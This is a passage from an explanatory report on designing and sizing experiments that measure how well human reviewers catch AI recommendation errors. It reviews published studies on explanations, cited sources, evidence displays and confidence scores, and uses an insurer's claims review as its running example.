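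*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) is a registered experiment in which about 600 people will each complete eight tasks with AI recommendations. The experiment varies the difficulty of the tasks and whether the recommendation is correct, so the results can show accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. But the public record lists overall task accuracy as the only primary outcome, and its entry for the smallest detectable effect is blank. The record also lists no condition in which people complete the tasks without AI.

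### Between-person, within-person and factorial designs

In a between-person design, each participant works with only one version of the screen, so nothing they learn from one version can affect their work with another. But people differ widely in skill and care, so the groups must be large enough for those differences to average out.

In a within-person design, every participant uses all the versions and serves as their own comparison. This is useful when the reviewers are specialists and only a few are available, but the results are misleading when experience with one version carries over to the next. Anthis and colleagues measured one kind of carry-over. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, each worth 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid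 was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a run of errors on the first screen may distrust the second, and the experimenter would mistake that distrust for an effect of the second screen.

Learning causes a similar problem, because people improve with practice and whichever version comes last has an advantage. A participant who has just used a screen full of warnings may also guess that the experiment is about catching errors and stay alert after the warnings are gone. Experimenters usually randomise the order of the versions and use different cases for each. Randomising the order balances out practice, but it does not remove carry-over that is stronger in one direction than the other. The experimenter can check for this by analysing only the first version each person used, which amounts to a smaller between-person experiment.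 Typical studies last one session and give no feedback, so neither design measures what an organisation's reviewers will have learned after six months.

A factorial design varies two or more features at once and includes every combination. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI estimate. They tested every combination of two AI models and three formats: no explanation, a standard explanation of which house features influenced the estimate, and the same explanation with highlights on the features through which the model added information that people lacked. The two models were about equally accurate, but one used two house features that the researchers had made unintelligible to people.

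With that model, the highlighted explanation reduced people's pricing error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the standard explanation and 6.0 for no explanation. With the other model, the highlighted explanation reduced error by only 5.3 points, below that model's average of 6.0 across the three formats. Whether the highlights helped therefore depended on the model, which an experiment with only one model could not have shown. The experiment measured the size of pricing errors, so it does not establish whether people caught more of the models' wrong estimates. Everyone saw each house first without the AI and then with it, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. This applies to all six combinations of model and explanation format, so comparisons among them remain fair.

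Factorial designs can also separate the effects of several changes to a screen. Suppose the insurer adds the policy clause, a confidence score and a warning together, and detection rises by ten points. The warning might have caused the whole increase, or the clause might have added 15 points while the confidence score took away five. An insurer that wrongly credits the clause could remove the warning that helped. To measure each part's effect, the insurer has to test the parts separately and together, as a fact-checking experiment with ten conditions did. The used-car experiment's four interfaces also formed a factorial design, which is why its results could point to the separate verdicts, rather than the explanations, as the more likely cause of the lower detection rate.

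### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors with the recommendation alone, and the insurer wants to be able to detect a rise to 50%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent judgements that each group must supply:

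n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² / (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 387

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The figure 0.45 is the average of the two detection rates, and the square roots reflect how much individual judgements vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take about four times as many judgements as detecting a rise of ten.

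All 387 must be judgements of wrong recommendations, since correct ones contribute nothing to the detection rate. A participant who reviews 30 claims, 20% of them wrong, supplies six. But six judgements from one person carry less information than six from different people, because someone who is careless about one claim is likely to be careless about the next. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if one person's judgements are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if they are all the same. With m judgements per person, the total must grow by a factor called the design effect:

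Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For six judgements and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. The group must therefore supply 387 × 1.5, or about 581 judgements, which at six each takes 97 people. With three groups, the experiment needs 291. The table changes one assumption at a time, rounding up:

| Assumptions | Wrong cases per person | Design effect | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
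| 30 claims each, 20% wrong, ρ = 0.1 | 6 | 1.5 | 581 | 97 |
| 5% wrong | 1.5 | 1.05 | 407 | 271 |
| 60 claims each | 12 | 2.1 | 813 | 68 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 6 | 2.0 | 774 | 129 |
| Significance level of 0.5% | 6 | 1.5 | 986 | 165 |

Lowering the share of wrong recommendations to 5% nearly triples the number of people needed. (Each person would see an average of one and a half wrong claims, so half the participants would see one and half two, which adds a few more people.) Doubling the number of claims per person reduces the number of people needed by less than a third, and even with unlimited claims each group would need about 39 people. The 2026 guidelines recommend the 0.5% significance level for new claims about the effects of AI. They also warn that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times the sample. An insurer testing whether the clause helps new reviewers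 more than experienced ones would therefore need nearly 400 people per group.

False rejections need their own sample-size calculation. The 97 people in each group would each judge 24 correct recommendations, giving 2,328 judgements per group. The design effect for 24 judgements per person is 3.3, so these are equivalent to only about 705 independent judgements. Detecting a rise in false rejections from 20% to 25% takes about 1,094 independent judgements per group, or roughly 150 people. An experiment large enough to establish that the clause helps could easily miss a five-point rise in false rejections.

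Many experiments are far smaller. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people in each group and four wrong answers per person. If ρ was 0.1, each group's 80 judgements were worth about 62 independent ones, enough to detect a change from 40% only if it was at least about 25 points. Error recovery differed widely among their AI-assisted groups, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). A null result from groups this small is weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

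These calculations treat the cases the algorithm gets wrong as interchangeable. If all 97 people see the same six errors, the insurer learns a lot about those six but little about others. Drawing each person's cases from a larger pool makes the result more general.

### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are easy to recruit in large numbers, but they may lack the knowledge to recognise an error whatever the screen shows. A feature that supplies basic knowledge might help them but be redundant for experienced claims reviewers, who might benefit from technical evidence that could confuse crowd workers. The insurer could use crowd workers to eliminate designs that people misread, then test the rest on its own staff.

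Participants also need a reason to care about each kind of mistake, and payment can provide one. Someone who thinks a recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong should accept it if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but reject it if missing an error is three times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation. If the experimenter pays a flat fee, participants have to guess how bad each mistake is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend telling participants how the researchers will score their decisions and using the same scoring rule to pay them. If the insurer pays for each correct decision but then judges reviewers by the detection rate, some reviewers will score poorly because they made the decisions that maximised their expected pay.

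### What a rational reviewer could have achieved

Hullman and colleagues also judge whether a decision is flawed by comparing people with a rational agent, an idealised decision-maker who takes in everything on the screen, weighs it correctly and chooses the option with the best expected score. If that agent could not work out the best choice from what participants were told, a poor result does not demonstrate bias. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to support that conclusion.

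They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights that may be delayed. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but nobody tells them how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence score means. If those who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the researchers might conclude that explanations cause overreliance, even though a rational agent could not have known which predictions to follow either. An organisation can still use such an experiment to measure how many errors get through, but the result would not show that its reviewers are at fault.

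*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. The experimenter records each person's answer before showing them the algorithm's recommendation. For each case, the rational agent then chooses between the two.

Suppose a reviewer and the algorithm judge the same 100 claims. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 10, and they disagree on the other 40. Among those 40, the algorithm is right on 18 of the 20 claims with typed documents and 8 of the 20 with handwritten ones. Nothing else on the screen helps to tell whether the algorithm is right.

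| Policy | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the reviewer's answer | 64 |
| Always follow the algorithm | 76 |
| Follow the algorithm on typed claims only | 80 |
| Follow it on 30 of the 40 disagreements, choosing the best 30 | 78 |
| Follow it on 30 of the 40, ignoring the type of document | 73, on average |

Guo and colleagues call the score of the better blanket policy, 76, the rational baseline, and 80 the rational benchmark. A reviewer who follows the algorithm on 30 disagreements and scores 73 is seven correct decisions short of the benchmark. The highest expected score for anyone who follows it on 30 disagreements is 78, so two of the seven are lost by following it too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other five are lost by following it on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical could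 recover the first two, but the reviewer must notice that handwriting matters to recover the other five.

The algorithm made 24 errors in this example, and even the rational agent catches only 12. It misses the ten on which the reviewer's own answer was also wrong and two on typed claims, where following the algorithm was the sensible choice. Reviewers could not be expected to catch all 24 from what the screen showed. An extreme case is a claim that rests on a forged receipt that only a later police investigation exposes. Including it in the test lowers every group's detection rate without helping the insurer evaluate the clause.

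Guo and colleagues' method changed the interpretation of some published experiments. In an experiment on law-school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because people relied too much on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too often but lost little by doing so, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was barely above the score for always following it, which means no screen could have made the participants much more useful.

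The benchmark is harder to calculate when every case is different, because the researcher cannot observe how often the algorithm is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by assuming the collected data show the true probabilities, which overstates how well the rational agent would perform, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They based their main results on the upper limit and report that the lower one led to the same conclusions. Their benchmark also allows the agent only two answers, so it does not fit tasks such as pricing, where a person can choose a figure in between.

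An explanation derived only from the case and the recommendation cannot raise the benchmark, because the rational agent already sees both. It can help real reviewers only by getting them to use that information better, which they often have room to do. In data from an experiment on detecting fake videos, Guo and colleagues found that the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people who had seen those predictions captured only about 30%. New evidence, such as a document missing from the file, can raise the benchmark. Hullman and colleagues advise simulating the rational agent before recruiting anyone. If the agent scores no better with the new evidence, the insurer can drop the feature or choose different test cases.

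## Explanations and evidence shown with a recommendation

Designers use the word "explanation" for three different things. In an insurer's claims system, an explanation might be a reason for the algorithm's recommendation, such as "the damage came from a flood, which the policy excludes". It might show which parts of the claim file influenced the algorithm most, by highlighting words or laying a heatmap over a photograph. Or it might be material the reviewer can use to check the recommendation, such as the policy clause or the rainfall record for that day.

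Reasons and marks usually add nothing to what is already in the file or the verdict, whereas outside evidence, such as a rainfall record, may be new to the reviewer. These categories overlap in practice, because a language model's written reasons may include outside facts. If those facts come without a source, the reviewer has to trust the same system whose verdict is in doubt.

### Reasons and highlights that raise agreement

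By 2020, several experiments had found that people made more accurate decisions when they were shown explanations for an AI system's recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with such a system more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them notice mistakes.

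Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third group answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 participants.

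Every assisted participant saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that contributed most to the answer, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% with the highlights as well. In none of the tasks did an explanation significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence alone, even when a person rather than a program had chosen the words to highlight.

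These flat averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations raised people's threshold for rejecting the AI's answer.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that participants may have noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it. Most unaided people judged the reviews the AI got wrong correctly, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right.

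The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI's confidence was low. In this version, the screen highlighted words supporting the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and words supporting both answers when it was low. People agreed less with the low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. This is probably because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases in each set of reviews, so rejecting more of its answers indiscriminately would lose more correct answers than it gained. The second set of highlights apparently did not help people enough to identify the seven wrong answers.

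Written reasons may be more persuasive than highlights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors and the rest recruited online, to judge whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied a verdict that was right on 80% of the messages. Each participant judged 20 messages with each of five displays. The first row of the table gives unaided accuracy on messages that the AI got wrong, and the other rows give the detection rate:

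| Display | Tutors | Online participants | Mean seconds per message (tutors / online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48.4% | 46.4% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 34.0% | 24.5% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 34.6% | 20.8% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 25.0% | 20.3% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 28.2% | 16.1% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Showing the AI's verdict caused most of the drop in error detection. Written reasons lowered detection further (p = 0.004), while highlights had no detectable effect (p = 0.482). Reasons also made people less likely to reject correct verdicts, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts with each display, and in three of those the AI had called good praise ineffective, so the results mostly concern one kind of error.

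People took several seconds longer per message when they were shown reasons or highlights, but they caught no more errors. The extra time suggests that reviewers don't miss errors simply because they skip the explanations. Some may have read the reasons carefully and found them convincing.

Heatmaps do for images roughly what highlights do for text. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiment, one group saw a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had most influenced the AI's answer. This group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw only the answer, though the groups were small. A heatmap can expose an error if it highlights something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. But it is unlikely to help much if it highlights the right part of the image, because the reviewer still doesn't know whether the algorithm interpreted that part correctly.

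### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that many explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no more reason to check than they had before. For example, an AI system might explain its estimate of the calories in a photographed meal by listing an estimate for each ingredient, but judging every item is hardly easier than estimating the whole meal.

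The account is easiest to follow with a maze. Suppose an AI system names the exit that a maze leads to, and it is wrong 20% of the time. A participant earns 10 cents for each correct answer and values time at $12 an hour, or one cent for every three seconds. If checking always reveals the right exit, it gains the participant 10 cents on the one maze in five where the AI is wrong and nothing on the others. That is an average of two cents per maze, which is worth six seconds. The participant should check whenever it takes less time than that. The checking times in this table are invented:

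| Maze | What the AI shows | Time to check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Exit only | 4 seconds | Yes |
| Small | Exit, with the path drawn on the maze | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Large | Exit only | 60 seconds | No |
| Large | Exit, with the path drawn on the maze | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Large | Exit, with the path in words ("left, up, right…") | 60 seconds | No |

In the large maze, checking the recommendation is worthwhile for the participant only if the explanation is a drawn path, because following written directions step by step takes as long as solving the maze. In the small maze, checking is worthwhile even without an explanation.

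Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern in five experiments with 731 people. Their mazes had four possible exits and came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. A simulated AI was right on 80% of them, and whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the first experiment, drawing the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in the small ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. In the second experiment, people overrelied more with written directions than with drawn paths, and about as much with written directions as with no explanation.

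The third experiment made the AI's mistakes obvious by changing the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit with this display, but only 15 people used it. In the fourth, raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents per maze reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes. The second and third experiments reused participants from earlier ones as comparison groups, so the evidence is a little less extensive than the number of experiments suggests.

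In an exploratory analysis, the drawn paths also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. This suggests that they did more than make people suspicious of the AI. The AI was right on four mazes out of five, so people who had only become more willing to reject its answers would probably have become less accurate.

Few explanations can be checked as conclusively as a path through a maze, where a person can tell whether the AI's answer is right by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review don't allow such a check. When the AI wrongly calls a review positive, the cheerful words it highlights really are in the review, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake. An explanation that is easy to check therefore reduces overreliance only if checking it can expose the error.

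A designer can apply this test before running an experiment. The insurer could time a few reviewers as they check claims with and without the proposed display, and see whether they can tell from the display that a recommendation is wrong. A reviewer can compare the policy clause with the cause of the damage in seconds, which can expose a misapplied exclusion. Checking a one-paragraph summary of a 40-page file requires reading the whole file.

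By the same calculation, people have less reason to check when errors are rare. If the AI in the example were wrong on 2% of mazes, checking would gain an average of 0.2 cents, worth 0.6 seconds of a person's time. Even the drawn path would take longer than that to check.

### Written reasoning with visible flaws

Written reasons can help readers spot an error if they have what they need to follow the argument. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT's answers, six of which were right. Participants who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones and accepted 62.5% of the right ones. Those who also saw ChatGPT's reasoning corrected 47.5% and accepted 89.2%. Both figures improved, so the reasoning appears to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw the reasoning had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, against 60%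 for ChatGPT alone.

In the same researchers' visual-puzzle experiment, the group with written explanations had the lowest error recovery of the four assisted groups, though not significantly so. The effort needed to check an explanation may explain the contrast. An LSAT question is a short text containing everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. A written explanation of a visual pattern is more like written directions through a maze, because the reader has to translate every phrase back into the picture.

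The LSAT result is promising but uncertain. Each group again had only 20 people, and the 20-point gain in error recovery is a little over twice its standard error if each person's judgements are somewhat correlated. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, and one is presumably a mistake. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people in each LSAT group and found that explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Their explanations were arguments that a person had written to a uniform standard, including for wrong answers, whereas a language model's own argument for a wrong answer may contain more noticeable mistakes.

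Some AI explanations contradict themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 Americans answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. The researchers had ChatGPT write explanations for one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 12 questions. Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

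Participants were more accurate when a wrong answer came with one of these contradictory explanations than when it came with a consistent one. However, the researchers had not planted the contradictions, and all three arose on different questions from the consistent explanations. The questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier for other reasons. The explanations were also under 180 words and required no special knowledge. People would presumably miss more contradictions in a ten-page report.

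Organisations can't rely on contradictions in an algorithm's explanations to reveal every error. Nine of the 12 incorrect explanations were consistent, and participants overrelied most when they saw one of these. Asking a language model for more polished explanations could therefore make its errors harder to catch.

### Sources that readers can open

The same experiment tested links to web pages, which came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination of Theta's answer being right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers found that all of the linked pages were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a participant who opened them could discover the error.

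With only two possible answers to each question, all four measures follow from the published accuracy figures:

| Display | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

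A negative d′ means that participants rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible, which made errors unusually hard to catch.

When there was no explanation, sources raised d′, which measures how well people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, by 0.49. That is about three times the standard error if every judgement is treated as independent. Sources helped people accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. Explanations mainly raised c, the tendency to accept answers, so people accepted more correct and wrong answers alike, whether or not they had sources. Participants who had both sources and an explanation detected only 23.1% of wrong answers, barely more than when they saw the answer alone. An insurer that showed the policy clause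 beneath a fluent explanation might lose much of the clause's benefit.

Participants opened at least one source on only about a quarter of the questions that had them. Some evidently used what they found, since 45 later wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked pages. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers with sources (1.39 minutes on average) than on wrong answers without them (0.89 minutes), and the difference was smaller for right answers. But 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources. They treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, which is a poor guide when a system can attach links to any answer.

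A smaller study by the same researchers suggests how sources can help. Sixteen people worked through questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The participant didn't need to redo the whole calculation to find the mistake, because the source showed that the assumed board size was wrong.

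People may also respond to the look of evidence rather than its content. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced trivia players who answered questions in teams, saw suggestions with written explanations from two AI systems, and then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the features that won people's trust, such as quotations, differed from those that best predicted a correct suggestion, such as coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question.

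The explanations in that study came from 16 different systems, and Gor and colleagues did not assign them at random, so the systems that cited clues may simply have given better answers. The result also concerns people who were wrong and needed to accept correct advice. It does not show that cited clues help anyone catch a wrong recommendation.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared reasons and evidence in more detail. Participants judged whether individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The full set contained 1,918 sentences from answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

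They also trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences. It broke each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, wrote its reasoning about each claim and then judged the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common judgement. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with that judgement as the AI's confidence.

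Jain and colleagues compared the displays on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI judged only 60.5% of these correctly, and unaided people did better. The researchers chose these sentences because they wanted the AI to judge the others alone. Dividing the work this way made the final verdicts more accurate than the AI's own.

The researchers divided online workers into ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help from the AI, although its members could search the web themselves. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

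- One group saw the search results, and another saw the search results with the quotations the AI had selected.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's judgement, its confidence, and its reasoning with the evidence behind it.
- One group saw a two-sided debate, in which one complete output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not.

Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% without help to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, and neither differed significantly from no help. A chart caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears in the statistical results and fits the breakdown below.

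The next table separates the sentences on which the AI's judgement was right from those on which it was wrong. For people who did not see the judgement, "rejecting" it means giving the opposite answer. The 45% is not a published figure but follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%:

| Display | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
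| Search results and evidence | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | about 45% | 14% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Adding the AI's reasoning and overall judgement made people much more likely to agree with it, and they missed many errors they would have caught on their own. Detection fell significantly (p < 0.001) despite an on-screen warning that the output could be misleading. Showing the judgement with only the AI's confidence also lowered detection (p = 0.042). Neither the judgement alone nor the reasoning without the judgement lowered it significantly. Overreliance was clearest when people saw a judgement along with apparent support for it.

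People who saw only the search results and evidence had no verdict to copy, but they still benefited from the AI's research. The quotations could also be sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since they classified the assistance as right or wrong by its final judgement. The 64.0% therefore doesn't measure what people do when the evidence itself is misleading.

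Even the best display, which showed evidence, did little to help people catch more errors. Their detection rate was 64.0%, not significantly higher than the 61.5% they achieved alone. The overall improvement came from fewer mistakes on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. Unlike the fuller displays, the evidence helped people without making them miss errors they could catch alone. The overall improvement is also less certain than its p-value suggests, since it was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unaided group.

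The choice between displays still depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Among 1,000 sentences like these, the AI would be wrong on 395. People shown search results and evidence would miss about 142 of those errors. People also shown the AI's reasoning and judgement would miss about 217, but they would reject about 40 fewer correct judgements. Showing only the search results and evidence is therefore better unless rejecting a correct judgement is almost twice as harmful as missing an error.

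However, an organisation can't always copy this display, because it worked without a recommendation and many review steps exist so that a person can approve or reject one. The insurer could show the clause and the relevant documents first and the verdict later, but that would change the order of the work as well as the contents of the screen, so it would need a separate test.

The debate gave people the best case for each side. It prevented overreliance, but people gained nothing from it when the AI was right. It contained twice as much text as any other display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it. They had also not trained the model to argue both sides, so a model with that training might help more.

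All nine kinds of assistance increased the time people spent on each sentence. People took the longest with search results alone, which produced no clear benefit. Selecting quotations therefore seems to have been an important part of the AI's contribution, because it spared people from sorting through irrelevant results.

The study also complicates the idea that people overrely on AI when checking it isn't worth the effort. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided workers with the bonus were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those without it (p = 0.049). But among workers offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgement still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that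 larger rewards reduced overreliance in mazes, where anyone who made the effort could see the AI's path cross a wall. Extra effort may achieve less when the reasoning is plausible and the flaw is hard to find.

### When reviewers become more skilled

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. About 470 people took part in each of four conditions. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided accuracy rose to 74.1%, from 67.3% in the earlier round. Search results and evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

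Practice is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not assign some workers to practise and others not to. Weaker workers may have dropped out between the rounds, and some people had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking projects. The comparison between displays within the later round does not depend on which explanation is right. These workers were better at the task when they worked alone, and the same AI output could help them less.

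More skilled reviewers gain less from an AI's correct judgements, because they would have reached many of them alone, and they have more correct answers to lose when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of cases, and a display brings all reviewers to 85% accuracy where the AI is right and 45% where it is wrong. Every reviewer then scores 69% overall. A reviewer who would have scored 65% alone gains four percentage points, while one who would have scored 75% loses six.

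An organisation could test a display on newly hired reviewers, find that it helps them, and install it, but a year later the display could be making the same reviewers perform worse. The organisation would notice only if it repeated the comparison with unaided reviewers from time to time.

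## Confidence scores, highlights and the choice of cases for review

Explanations and evidence can help a reviewer check a recommendation, but they don't show which recommendations most need checking. An organisation can use the algorithm's own uncertainty to identify these. It can show a confidence score beside each recommendation, highlight the uncertain parts of a longer output, or send only the uncertain cases to a person. These methods help only to the extent that the algorithm's confidence is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

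### Calibration and separation

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the cases marked 80% are right. A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose three systems each make 1,000 recommendations and get 800 of them right:

| System | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
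| B | 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| B | 65% | 500 | 325 | 175 |
| C | 99% | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 200 | 0 | 200 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same on every case, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose which cases to check. System B is also calibrated, and a reviewer who checked only the cases marked 65% would see 175 of the 200 errors. System C is badly calibrated, since everything it marks 90% is wrong, but its score perfectly separates correct answers from errors.

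A common measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. That chance is 50% for system A, 73% for B and 100% for C.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. An organisation with enough past cases can group them by score and replace each score with the share of cases in its group that the system got right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by sorting its raw scores into 200 groups. The same procedure would fix system C but would not help system A, whose cases all fall into one group.

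Even system B gives 25 wrong recommendations a score of 95%. A calibrated score of 95% means that one case in 20 is wrong, so these errors don't mean the score is faulty. But a reviewer who relaxes whenever the score is high will miss all of them.

How well a confidence score separates correct verdicts from errors depends partly on how the designer obtains it. Agarwal and colleagues tried two ways of getting GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true. When they used the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, the resulting verdicts were 73.3% accurate. When they prompted the model to give a probability in its answer, accuracy was 67.5%, barely above the 66% from calling every statement true. The probabilities in the answers often appeared to be rounded, which loses information. Designers can't easily get next-word probabilities from newer reasoning models.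 They can instead run the model many times and count how often it reaches the same verdict, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking study, but 50 runs per case cost far more than one.

A confidence score can also separate right answers from wrong ones well on average but fail on the cases where the reviewer needs it. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, each AI suggestion came with a confidence score. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide whose answer to take worked little better than chance. On one question, one AI suggested carbon with 93% confidence and the other suggested nitrogen with 87%, and the team correctly answered nitrogen.

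That test was hard because the question writers tried to make the questions difficult for both people and machines, and the 16 AI systems came from different builders who calculated confidence in different ways. Results might be better for ordinary recommendations from a single system. Still, a score may look good across all cases largely because of easy ones that the reviewer would have got right anyway, so an organisation should also measure separation on the cases where its reviewers and its algorithm disagree.

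### What people do with a score

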